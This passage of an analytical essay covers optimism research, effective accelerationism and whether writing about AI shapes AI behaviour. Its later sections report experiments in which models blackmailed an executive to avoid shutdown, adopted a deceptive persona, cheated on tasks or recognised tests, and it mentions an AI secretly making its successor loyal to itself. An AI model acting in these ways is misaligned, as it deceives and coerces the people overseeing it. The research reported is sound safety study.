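This may not support More's "positive expectations", because, as Oettingen and Mayer point out, expectations draw on past performance. A student with excellent marks will expect more offers and get them, so his expectation may be a good forecast without having helped him. Daydreams don't depend on past performance in the same way, and Oettingen and Mayer think daydreaming lets people enjoy success in advance, which removes the need to work for it.

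Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, tested this by asking 164 female students to picture themselves in a beautiful pair of high-heeled shoes. Half then imagined everyone admiring them, while the others asked themselves whether the shoes were really so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, which the researchers used as a sign of energy, fell by 1.7 points in the first group and hardly changed in the second. This difference is tiny, and the task required little energy. In another experiment, 50 students believed they were about to compete for a $200 essay prize, and those who imagined winning felt less energetic than those who imagined things going badly.

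Kappes and Oettingen also had students imagine either a perfect week ahead or simply the week ahead. Among the forty who returned seven days later, those who had imagined a perfect week reported accomplishing less. However, two of the seven questions asked how disappointed the students were and how the week compared with what they had imagined. Students who had pictured a perfect week would probably score worse on both, even if they got as much done as the others. Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2019), in *From Feeling Good to Doing Good*, still conclude that positive fantasies make people feel accomplished and happy while lowering their effort and success. Their review comes from the same research group, so it is not an independent check.

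In an older experiment that Oettingen and Mayer describe, people who imagined failing at an anagram test did better on it than people who imagined succeeding, but only if nobody had asked them how well they expected to do. Among people who had to state an expectation first, those who imagined success did better. Making a forecast before daydreaming may prevent some of the harm, though one experiment with anagrams is weak evidence.

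In *Defensive pessimism* (1986), Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor named a strategy in which people set low expectations to keep their anxiety from becoming debilitating. They reported that these people did worse when told they would do well, while the same encouragement didn't hurt optimists. A Vanderbilt University student tried to repeat this result in an undergraduate thesis, *The Effect of Encouragement on Defensive Pessimism as an Anxiety Amplifier*, using three sets of 15 anagrams, and found no such harm. The thesis can't overturn the original result, but it is a reason for caution. In a darts experiment that Kappes and Oettingen cite, people who imagined missing and correcting their aim scored better than people who imagined perfect throws, whether they were optimists or defensive pessimists. These results give some support to Yudkowsky's 1999 claim that negative states produce better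 thinking, but only when people picture a mistake and then work out how to correct it.

### Missing deadlines

Optimists also misjudge how long their work will take. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. According to Changing Minds' *Planning Fallacy*, the students predicted an average of 33.9 days and took 55.5, which is 64% longer. Even their average estimate for how long it would take if everything went as badly as possible, 48.6 days, was too short. According to *Backward planning*, later researchers have found the same bias in many kinds of personal, academic and paid work. Brunnermeier (2008), in *The Planning Fallacy*, adds that people tend to leave most of the work until the end.

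Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people underestimate their own completion times but not other people's. When they plan their own work, they imagine the steps going as intended and don't think about similar past jobs. If they remember that an earlier job ran late, they explain the delay in a way that makes it seem irrelevant, perhaps by blaming a broken computer or the flu.

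Treating a setback as a one-off is very close to what Seligman counted as optimism. This habit can help a person persist, as when a sales agent makes another call after a refusal. It can also make her a worse forecaster, as when a student dismisses one delay and doesn't allow for the next. It probably would have helped More's unsuccessful job applicant get to her next interview, but it would not have helped her decide how many months of savings she needed.

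In his essay *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky recommends ignoring whatever seems special about a project and asking how long similar projects took. He says asking an experienced outsider is even better. He limits this advice to projects that broadly resemble earlier ones.

### Dangers that many people share

None of these researchers studied a danger in which one party's mistake could kill people who had no say in the decision, so whether their results apply to AI is open to argument. The closest data concern risks that people take with their own welfare. Tenney and colleagues cite earlier work in which excessive optimism weakened people's motivation to protect themselves. An NYU publication list includes two randomised trials from 2025 on whether thinking about a feared future affects people's decisions to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Infection is a shared danger, but people can get vaccinated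 individually, so researchers can compare thousands of their decisions, which they can't do with extinction.

Insurance agents benefit from optimism partly because they lose almost nothing when a call fails. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agent has a 2% chance of making a sale on each call. After 50 calls, he has a 64% chance of at least one sale. If optimism keeps him going for another ten, his chance rises to 70%. Now suppose that each trial of a new technology has a 2% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance of disaster is likewise 64% after 50 trials and 70% after 60.

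AI research may involve both kinds of attempt. Someone looking for ways to make AI safe can try dozens of ideas on small models and fail harmlessly each time, and she needs the resilience of a good insurance agent. Switching on a system that might escape its makers' control would be more like the dangerous trial. Someone who thinks developers will always be able to correct their mistakes will say that AI has few or no such trials. If she is right, the studies of salesmen apply to AI fairly well, but those studies can't show whether she is right.

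Metropolitan Life's income depended on how well its agents did on average, but when several companies can each release a dangerous system, the outcome may depend on the most confident one. If five companies independently consider a system that is in fact unsafe, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 41%. If optimism raises each company's chance of error to 20%, the combined chance rises to 67%. Real companies read the same research and would tend to make the same mistakes, which would lower both combined figures.

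Optimistic schedules could also be dangerous. If a company allows a year for safety work and misjudges it as badly as the psychology students misjudged their theses, the work will take almost twenty months, and only about three-fifths of it will be done when the year is up. The engineers building the system will probably run late too, which gives the safety team more time. But the two delays don't simply cancel out, because the company has to wait until the system works and can then release it before testing is finished.

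Buehler and colleagues' finding about other people's deadlines suggests that someone outside the safety team should estimate how long its work will take, while the team can stay hopeful. This should help with familiar tasks, such as repeating last year's tests on a new model. An outsider would have much less evidence for estimating how long it will take to make a superhuman AI safe, because nobody has done it.

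## How did accelerationists make optimism a virtue again?

Effective accelerationists argued that moods about technology spread from person to person and affect what people build. On this view, spreading hope rather than gloom makes a good future more likely. Max More had offered optimism to individuals as a way to run their own lives. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who posted as Beff Jezos, and the investor Marc Andreessen wanted to change the mood of a whole industry, and they treated pessimists as opponents.

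### From a late-night joke to a manifesto

During the pandemic, Verdon was doing secret work at Google X, the company's laboratory for ambitious projects, and felt isolated. He began joining audio chats on Twitter at three in the morning to talk with a few other anonymous users about where civilisation was going. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), a transcript of a later chat, he recalls a "pervasive culture of negativity and pessimism" that he thought had spread through companies, the media and individuals.

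On 31 May 2022, one of the group tweeted that he had invented a new philosophy "with the boys". According to Know Your Meme, another user, swarthy, replied with its name, effective accelerationism. The name mocked effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and had become a major source of money and recruits for AI safety. It also borrowed from an older accelerationism, which was based on the British philosopher Nick Land's theories about capitalism and already had left-wing, right-wing and "unconditional" branches on Twitter.

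Six weeks later, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) gave the joke a theory. Jezos and bayeslord built on the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter can rearrange itself to capture more energy from its surroundings. They saw evolution, intelligence and capitalism as products of the same process, and wanted people to speed it up and have "faith" in it. At this stage, they asked for trust in this process more than for cheerfulness.

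By March 2023 Verdon was presenting the movement as a remedy for pessimism. In a Twitter conversation with Andreessen, recorded in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, he called e/acc "a memetic warfare weapon of positivity". (A meme here is an idea that spreads by imitation.) He said that talented friends had become depressed about the future because they read too much LessWrong and Yudkowsky, and that he had heard of some who killed themselves. His evidence about the deaths was second-hand and couldn't establish their cause, but it helps explain why he thought it was urgent to counter pessimism.

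Andreessen was more concerned about stagnation. He thought progress had been too slow since the 1970s, and that people who oppose new things had come to get the moral credit that builders used to get. He also suggested, without citing evidence from neuroscience, that the brain has a circuit for fear and another for curiosity but none for optimism. If he is right, people need help from the surrounding culture to be optimistic, but not to be afraid. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, said that accelerationists still lacked a catchy answer to the story of AI killing everyone.

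Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October. Many of its short sentences begin "We believe", as in a church creed. He wrote that a "demoralization campaign" had been running for six decades under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics". 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* notes that he also listed Verdon's account among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. By including existential risk in the campaign, Andreessen shifted attention from whether the risk is real to how talking about it affects people. But bad news, such as a serious diagnosis, can be demoralising and still be true.

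### Why optimism might be a duty

Put together from these texts and from Verdon's interviews, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. What people believe about the future affects what they build, fund and vote for.
2. People who expect disaster build less and demand more control, and they may even help to cause the disaster they fear.
3. When people fail to build useful technology, others lose lives and wealth that they could have had.
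4. So spreading pessimism does harm, and people have a duty to be optimistic, whatever the odds.

Beliefs about the future surely have some effect on what people build. Verdon says that memes are "upstream of capital and technology", meaning that culture affects which technologies people buy, vote for and produce. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, Lonsdale likewise presents e/acc as a "cultural counterforce" to movements that spread distrust.

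The claim about lost lives is where the odds matter. In the Manifesto, Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and he called the deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. Suppose, as generously as possible, that powerful AI would end all death on the day it arrived. On Bostrom's figure of 150,000 deaths a day, getting it a year sooner would save about 55 million people. But suppose that hurrying also adds r to the probability that AI kills all 8.2 billion people alive. The expected gain and loss are equal when

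r × 8.2 billion = 55 million, so r ≈ 0.0067

Hurrying by a year therefore saves lives on average if it adds less than about two-thirds of a percentage point to the risk of extinction, and loses lives if it adds more. Counting future generations would lower that threshold. An accelerationist may be right that the added risk is far smaller, or that hurrying makes people safer, but these are forecasts, so her conclusion would then depend on the odds.

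The duty to be optimistic, as Andreessen states it, applies whatever the odds. He quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says people have this duty because the future is open and they are responsible for what it contains. This is very close to Jason Crawford's prescriptive optimism, which leaves open what a person should work on. She can fulfil the duty by building AI, looking for ways to make it safe, or campaigning to stop it until it can be made safe. The argument about lost lives is a reason for her to prefer acceleration only if the odds are good enough.

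Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies, also calls himself a techno-optimist. He thinks optimism means recognising the risks of technology and working on them, and he criticised Andreessen for treating people who do this as the enemy. He complained that the Manifesto cites 56 allies and nobody who disagrees, and that Andreessen says he believes in testing ideas empirically but cites no empirical studies.

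Some of this is a little unfair. Andreessen does cite the economist William Nordhaus's finding that inventors capture only about 2% of the value of their technology, and he says his enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people. Marcus's main complaint is harder to answer. He found that the Manifesto doesn't mention Chernobyl, thalidomide or the threat of nuclear war, or acknowledge that safety rules have made flying remarkably safe. Without such examples, readers have no cases to compare when judging whether caution is worth its drawbacks.

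### Hyperstition

Nick Land and his circle used the word "hyperstition" in the 1990s for an idea that helps make itself real. Verdon applied it to moods in a 2023 interview with Lex Fridman, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He called the "doom mindset" hyperstitious, meaning that people who believe in a bad future make it more likely, and said that people who believe in a better future, and in their own ability to bring it about, make that more likely too. He wanted to engineer "viral optimism", and Fridman quoted his description of e/acc as a "memetic optimism virus".

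Verdon explained the mechanism more fully to the physicist Steve Hsu in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview recorded in 2026 at a conference in Berkeley. He relies on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference, in which a brain whose predictions don't match the world can either change the predictions or act to make the world fit them. Someone who expects to be warm and finds herself cold can accept that she was wrong or put on a coat. Verdon concludes that people obsessed with AI doom will steer towards it, just as drivers steer towards what they look at.

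The coat example works because the woman wants to be warm. A person who expects rain doesn't try to make it rain, and a driver who notices a hole in the road usually steers around it. Expecting a disaster could make it more likely or help people avoid it, so Verdon needs examples in which it made the disaster more likely, and he gave Hsu several.

| What Verdon says people brought about, or might | How it happens, on his account |
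|---|---|
| His company's new kind of computer chip | He was a "slightly insane optimist", so he tried to build it |
| A leaked virus | People obsessed with dangerous viruses explored how to make them and had an accident |
| Anthropic's trouble with the US administration | The company trained a model specifically for cyberattack |
| A war between people and machines | People try to unplug machines and bomb data centres, and machines that want to survive fight back |
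| The race to build human-level AI | Writers who warned of it described a product so powerful that the heads of AI companies wanted to make it |

Only the chip depends on confidence as William James's mountain leap did. In the other cases, people could cause the outcome whatever their mood. An optimistic virologist can still have a laboratory accident, and if dangerous research causes the harm, the obvious remedy is to control the research. (Verdon is sure that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, but scientists still dispute this.) A company might build an AI that is good at cyberattack without being obsessed with the subject, because skill at writing software probably helps with finding flaws in software.

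Verdon's example of the war comes close to the pessimists' argument. He thinks present AI systems have "little to no interest in self-persistence" and accuses pessimists of imagining them as greedy humans. But he accepts that this could change, and he expects machines that want to survive to respond badly to people who try to destroy them. Safety writers also fear machines that resist being switched off, but they would rather avoid building them, while Verdon would rather people didn't threaten them.

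The last example counts against the claim that pessimists hold technology back. Verdon credits them with starting the current boom in AI, because their vivid picture of a machine as capable as a person gave companies a goal and a supply of worried, very clever recruits. He regrets that they had a single all-powerful system in mind. If he is right about the boom, frightening stories can make people build faster.

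Verdon also tells a frightening story about the future. When Hsu asked what would happen if the pessimists won, he said he almost didn't want to think about it, in case he gave them ideas. He then described a world government with a single AI that understands people well enough to make them consent to anything, and said he would rather die than let that happen. By his own theory, describing this future might have made it more likely, but he presumably did so because a warning can help people avoid what it describes.

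### Optimism from physics

Verdon also makes a forecast, and he doesn't think it depends on anyone's mood. He told Fridman that the laws of physics say the future will be "better and grander statistically". His measure of "better" is the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. In the astronomer Carl Sagan's version, a civilisation that uses P watts has the rating

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

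Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, for a rating of 0.73. Hsu imagined aliens returning to find that someone here had captured half the Sun's energy, which would be about 1.9 × 10²⁶ watts, for a rating of 2.03. The rating depends only on power use, so a prosperous human civilisation and machines that had replaced everyone would be rated the same if they used the same power.

Verdon and someone with a very high p(doom) could therefore both be right about the future. In the Notes, he and bayeslord wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so it does not require intelligence to stay in living bodies. Yudkowsky suggested in 2023 that he and Verdon disagreed mainly about whether the outcomes were good, and hardly at all about which actions would lead to them. That may exaggerate their agreement, because Verdon told Hsu he wanted a "symbiotic outcome" in which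 AI helps people live longer and become more intelligent, and that he expected biological, hybrid and purely artificial minds to exist. His slogan is "accelerate or die", and he didn't claim that physics guarantees a place for humans.

A commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* objected to its advice to follow the "will of the universe". He imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer and explains how her decaying body will feed younger living things. The doctor may be right about the chemistry, but it doesn't follow that he ought to let her die. Verdon answers that pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of whether an organism will survive, so it makes more sense to aim at survival itself. He compares critics who want human beings at the centre of ethics to people who shouted at Galileo. But Galileo had evidence about where the Earth is, whereas no measurement could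 show that energy use matters more than people.

Verdon and bayeslord's argument against control uses a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher. As they put it, the average fitness of a population improves at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. Suppose all the firms in an industry start at the same size, then half grow by 20% a year and half shrink by 20%. The average growth factor is initially 1. After a year, the growing firms make up 60% of the industry, so the average is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 1.04. The increase of 0.04 equals the variance in growth factors. With growth and shrinkage of 10%, the variance is 0.01 and the average rises only to 1.01.

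The improvement happens because the bad firms shrink while the good ones carry on. If one bad firm could destroy all the others, variety would still produce better firms, but it would also make it more likely that none survived. Hsu put a version of this to Verdon, saying that the pessimists would happily accept as much variety as possible if they could minimize the risk of the very worst outcomes. Verdon replied that they can't make that trade, because major breakthroughs are also extreme and unpredictable events.

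People have made that trade in aviation, where the safety rules Marcus mentions prevent many crashes and manufacturers still compete to build better aeroplanes. An accelerationist could reply that passengers fly no faster than they did in 1970. How much progress people must give up for a given amount of safety probably varies by technology, and they can't use Fisher's theorem to work it out for AI.

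### What accelerationists share with the Extropians

Giulio Prisco, a veteran of the Extropians' mailing list, wrote in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) that extropy had set his mind on fire in the 1990s and that e/acc gave him "similar vibes". He thought the movement was about everything the list used to discuss, including nanotechnology, mind uploading, cryptography and space settlement, although its supporters talked mostly about AI. He also liked its libertarian politics. He had looked for reasons not to call himself an accelerationist and hadn't found any.

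Verdon's company, Extropic, designs chips that use random fluctuations in matter. Its name looks like a tribute to More's "extropy", but the resemblance, though strong, doesn't show that Verdon took his case for optimism from the Extropians. He bases both his chips and his philosophy on thermodynamics, where entropy is a central idea, so he could have made up an opposite for it himself, as Tom Bell and More did. Prisco mentions the company without saying where its name came from. In the Notes, Verdon and bayeslord credit England, Fisher and Land, and they contrast their movement with transhumanism. Verdon did not mention More when he told Hsu how e/acc began.

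Like More, Verdon gives people advice about their lives. He would tell a frightened young physicist to find work that moves civilisation up the Kardashev scale and not to let "doomerism" tear him down. He says that people often write to thank him for saving them from depression, and that one of them started a company instead of joining an AI safety laboratory. Such letters are weak evidence that his advice works, because people it didn't help have less reason to write. The two sides disagree about whether that change of career was good for the world.

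Verdon told Hsu that Twitter rewarded extreme opinions, so he deliberately took the position furthest from the prevailing one, whatever his own views were. He called Beff Jezos, his Twitter persona, an "instrumental character". He said that few people read a careful post, whereas he could publish a hundred short ones in a day. The account's forecasts are therefore poor evidence of what Verdon believes. He is milder when speaking as himself, and told Hsu that some regulation of AI might eventually be appropriate, though he preferred none until people understood the technology better.

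Accelerationists have also been less welcoming to critics than More was, at least in writing. More wanted optimists to show their ideas to a friendly but critical group. Bayeslord told Andreessen that the founders had published only bare principles because they were busy and didn't want to write 50,000-word replies to LessWrong. He thought the idea had survived partly because it was hard to define, which gave opponents less to attack. In *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)*, a LessWrong writer who felt unable to judge the physics noticed that the discussion was mostly memes, and had little hope of rigorous thinking behind them.

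Verdon answers that he will debate anyone in person. He went to Berkeley, which he called "the belly of the beast", to challenge the pessimists there and to be challenged himself. This is bolder than consulting a friendly group. But he also joked that he asks worried people whether they have an anxiety disorder, and said they reject his arguments because they fear losing their friends. He may be right about some of them, but a belief held for that reason can still be true, so he would also have to show that it is false.

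More's dynamic optimist had to match the strength of her beliefs to the evidence. Verdon accepts something similar in principle, since he says that even a careful reasoner goes wrong if she starts from bad assumptions, and that the laws of physics are the only fundamental assumptions. But he likes to compare ideas to viruses, and told Hsu that pessimism is one. An idea that spreads because it is good at spreading, as a virus does, may be true or false. Unlike More, who denied that progress is inevitable, Verdon says it is, but he also warns that pessimists could create a dark age. These two views are consistent only if the dark age would be temporary or local, which would make the pessimists less dangerous than he suggests.

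Verdon has another defence of exaggeration. "We created this movement to bring balance," he told Business Insider, and The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* likewise presents accelerationism as an overdue corrective to gloom. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of disaster and ten people in a room all say 40%. If ten accelerationists join them and say 0%, the average becomes 20%, which matches the evidence. But each of the twenty people has an expected Brier score of 0.20, which is worse than the 0.16 they would get with an honest estimate of 20%.

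A government that averaged everyone's views would benefit, but a young engineer who heard only one group would be as badly informed as ever. Verdon himself says that social media sorts people into like-minded groups. The accelerationists would also need an honest estimate of the risk to know that 40% was too high, and therefore which way to exaggerate.

### Calls for optimism in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 politicians and executives were making similar arguments without the physics. At the AI summit in Paris that February, the American vice-president, JD Vance, urged European leaders to look at AI "with optimism rather than trepidation" and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He was asking governments to regulate AI lightly, and he called that policy optimism. A government could adopt it because it expected few dangers, or because it expected many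 and thought its rules wouldn't help.

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, that combined optimism about the technology with what Clark called appropriate fear. Sacks thought the fear was a strategy for getting rules that would suit Anthropic. Verdon had raised a similar suspicion about AI companies when he talked to Fridman. If they are right, that is a good reason to examine the rules closely, but it doesn't show that the danger is small, because a company can gain from a correct warning.

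Jensen Huang made a claim closer to Verdon's in January 2026, when he told the podcast No Priors that respected people had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world. He thought these stories were scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. Huang's company sells the chips that this investment pays for, but he could still be right, since building safer systems costs money and frightened investors may not provide it.

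But fear has also brought money into AI. Verdon told Hsu that when he arrived in the Bay Area, about three years earlier, every AI laboratory was a "doomer lab", naming OpenAI and Anthropic. If he is right, people worried about AI founded two of the companies that have invested most in it. To support his claim, Huang would have to show that warnings have deterred more spending on safety than they have prompted.

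## Can expectations about AI fulfil themselves?

What people write about AI can change how AI behaves, because language models learn from that writing. The effect was large in one set of small experiments but mostly disappeared when OpenAI tried a larger model. Developers can control it by choosing the training text. Expectations also influence who builds AI and how carefully they build it. Gloomy expectations have probably sped up the technology, and they have also led people to make it safer.

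### How training text could shape an AI

In the first stage, pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, mostly from the internet. They often add midtraining, a shorter stage on better text. In post-training, they then demonstrate or reward the behaviour they want. The internet text includes stories about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and research papers on how an AI might deceive its makers. When the model has to act as an AI, it may therefore behave as AIs usually do in that text.

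Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who posts as TurnTrout, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that a model that learns to predict a blog post about powerful AIs having bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals itself. This is self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means pursuing goals the developers did not intend.

Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a harmless case in which researchers trained a model on sentences saying that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. In a less harmless case, while Anthropic was training Claude 4, an early version sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's published experiments. One of Turner's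 readers pointed out that the model mentioned Jones Foods, a chicken company that exists only in those experiments.

Turner told Transformer that the hypothesis was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that misbehaving models often do what bloggers had predicted. The bloggers' predictions may have caused the misbehaviour, they may simply have been correct, or researchers may look only for the misbehaviour they expect.

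Another reader, Bronson Schoen, made the good objection that deleting stories about robots won't remove a model's self-preservation if it can also learn this from stories about people. Researchers had traced a model's stated preference for staying switched on to the training texts that influenced it most. The most influential was a script about HAL, but the second was about an exhausted man who can't crawl away from a snake.

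### The pretraining experiments

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the hypothesis by training four models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading models have. Each trained on about 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in pretraining and about 50 billion in midtraining.

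The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For a second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced it with other text. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's invented documents showed AIs behaving badly when facing a high-stakes choice, and the other's showed them behaving well.

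The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each a choice between a good action and a bad one. In one question, based on a passage from the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. For 2,671 questions, the invented documents had covered similar situations, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

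| What the model read | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, even on questions they didn't cover. The evidence that gloomy text does harm is weaker. The gloomy documents raised the rate of bad actions from 45% to 51%, close to the 50% expected from random choice, and made no difference on the textbook questions. Filtering helped more, but the filter removed neutral and cheerful discussion of AI as well as the frightening kind, so pessimism may not have caused the harm.

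All four models went through the same post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs ended up behaving better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training. But when they introduced the bad examples only late in training, some of the harm remained.

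Good examples also worked when they were added only in the last 1% of training before post-training. The finished model then made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples were included throughout. Models trained on the good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average in tests of general ability. The team's earlier post, also called *Alignment Pretraining*, reported that further training on harmless tasks partly undid post-training, returning the models towards their earlier rates of bad choices.

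### Larger models

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, but left out safety training because it might have hidden the documents' effect.

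On the questions from the original experiment, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In tests closer to real conversations, the two copies that had read the documents showed no consistent difference, and both did at least as well as the third. On a test of concern for human well-being, the copy that had read about bad AIs even scored higher than the one that had read about good ones. When the three copies had to carry out tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly.

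OpenAI suggests that simply reading about the problem may have made it more salient to the models. If so, a frightening story might help as much as a cheerful one. The researchers caution that they may have used too little text or added it too late, and they tried only one kind of document.

Anthropic had better results with different documents. In 2025 it had published tests in which a model reads that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, earlier models sometimes used the affair to blackmail him, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account for researchers, attribute the blackmail mainly to a gap in safety training. That training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so when Claude had to act with tools, it fell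 back on what it had learned in pretraining. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

The researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs acting admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate tests, models trained on such documents kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good behaviour.

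Kutasov and colleagues wrote that Claude had "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction. According to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, Anthropic said the misbehaviour came primarily from internet text that portrays AI as evil. The experiments don't establish this, because stories about good AIs could reduce blackmail even if the model had learned it from something else, such as thrillers in which all the blackmailers are human.

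Training examples also worked better when they included the AI's reasons. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on cases in which an AI turned down a temptation, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, but some may have recognised it as a test. Transformer reports that in other evaluations, Sonnet 4 inferred that it was being tested less than 10% of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it over 80% of the time.

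The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, expects post-training to matter much more than stories. Its article *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* discusses an experiment in which invented documents saying that Claude cheats on tasks made Claude cheat more. Even simple post-training removed most of the effect. A reader replied that an AI may still fall back on characters from its pretraining in situations that post-training doesn't cover. Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail supports this reply, though the company then fixed the problem with more training.

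These experiments can't show whether the fix will keep working. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites Evan Hubinger's warning that the problem may get far worse when models start to think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because people have written much more negatively about those.

### Training without believing

A company can use this mechanism without anyone becoming more optimistic. Language models wrote the nearly 15 million documents for Tice and colleagues' experiments, depicting good or bad AIs as instructed. A developer who puts the chance of disaster at 80% can add documents about good AIs to her training data, and has more reason to do so than one who puts it at 1%.

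The helpful documents weren't especially cheerful either. Many describe an AI that considers deceiving people or seizing power and decides against it. Writing them required knowing how AIs might go wrong, and the researchers took most of their scenarios from articles and interviews about AI safety. They also thanked a group called Hyperstition for hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AIs. The group's name is Verdon's word for ideas that help bring about what they describe.

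One person's optimistic writing adds very little to the text used to train a model. Tice and colleagues included about 5.5 billion tokens of invented documents, or roughly 4 billion words, in each model's training data. Someone who wrote a thousand hopeful words a day for fifty years would produce about 18 million words, less than half of one percent of that amount. A company can give a small collection of documents much more influence by placing it late in training.

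Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, worried that people would use the hypothesis to blame "silly doomers" for the danger they described. Turner then added a note telling readers to intervene on AI training and leave human conversations alone, because self-censorship would hardly matter among trillions of tokens. He still thought public discussion would do some harm if the effect was strong and developers did nothing about it.

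To counter this effect, developers can filter stories about bad AIs out of the training text, label them as bad or add better ones. Filtering has a drawback, because an AI that helps people make later systems safe needs to know what can go wrong. If anyone has a duty because of this mechanism, it is the companies that choose the training text, and they can carry it out whether they are optimistic or pessimistic.

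### How fear brought people into AI

In a February 2023 tweet about artificial general intelligence (AGI), reprinted in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, had helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also says that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder.

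Altman helped found OpenAI, so he is a good witness to why it began. "More than anyone else" is only his opinion, and he may have enjoyed crediting a critic. But Yudkowsky's writing certainly reached people who went on to build AI, including Shane Legg of DeepMind.

Altman's account fits Verdon's explanation that frightening stories made AI sound powerful enough to be worth building. Yudkowsky may have recruited people by convincing them that AGI was possible, even when they rejected his view of how it would end.

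Fear can also make a founder think she should build AI before someone worse does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of disaster is 30% if a careless company gets there first and 10% if hers does. If she stays out, the careless company wins and the risk is 30%. If she enters and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 20%. But the race could make both companies hurry, and if that adds more than 10 percentage points to the risk, disaster is more likely than if she had stayed out.

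She may also be too optimistic about herself. If the risk with her company in the lead is really 25%, entering lowers the overall risk only to 27.5%, and a race that adds 3 percentage points would cancel the benefit. A founder who is very frightened of AI can therefore still do harm through overconfidence.

Governments could reason in the same way. A contributor to *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* suggested "Situational Awareness" as an example. This 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to reach superintelligence before China. If officials in either country believed that the other was racing, they would have a reason to start racing too.

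These warnings have also brought funding to safety research. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has directed $336 million to it. Nobody has measured how much later powerful AI would have arrived without the warnings, or whether its builders would have been less careful, so we can't tell whether the warnings did more harm than good. Altman's account should still trouble anyone who spreads fear in the hope of slowing AI down.

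### Warnings that prevent what they predict

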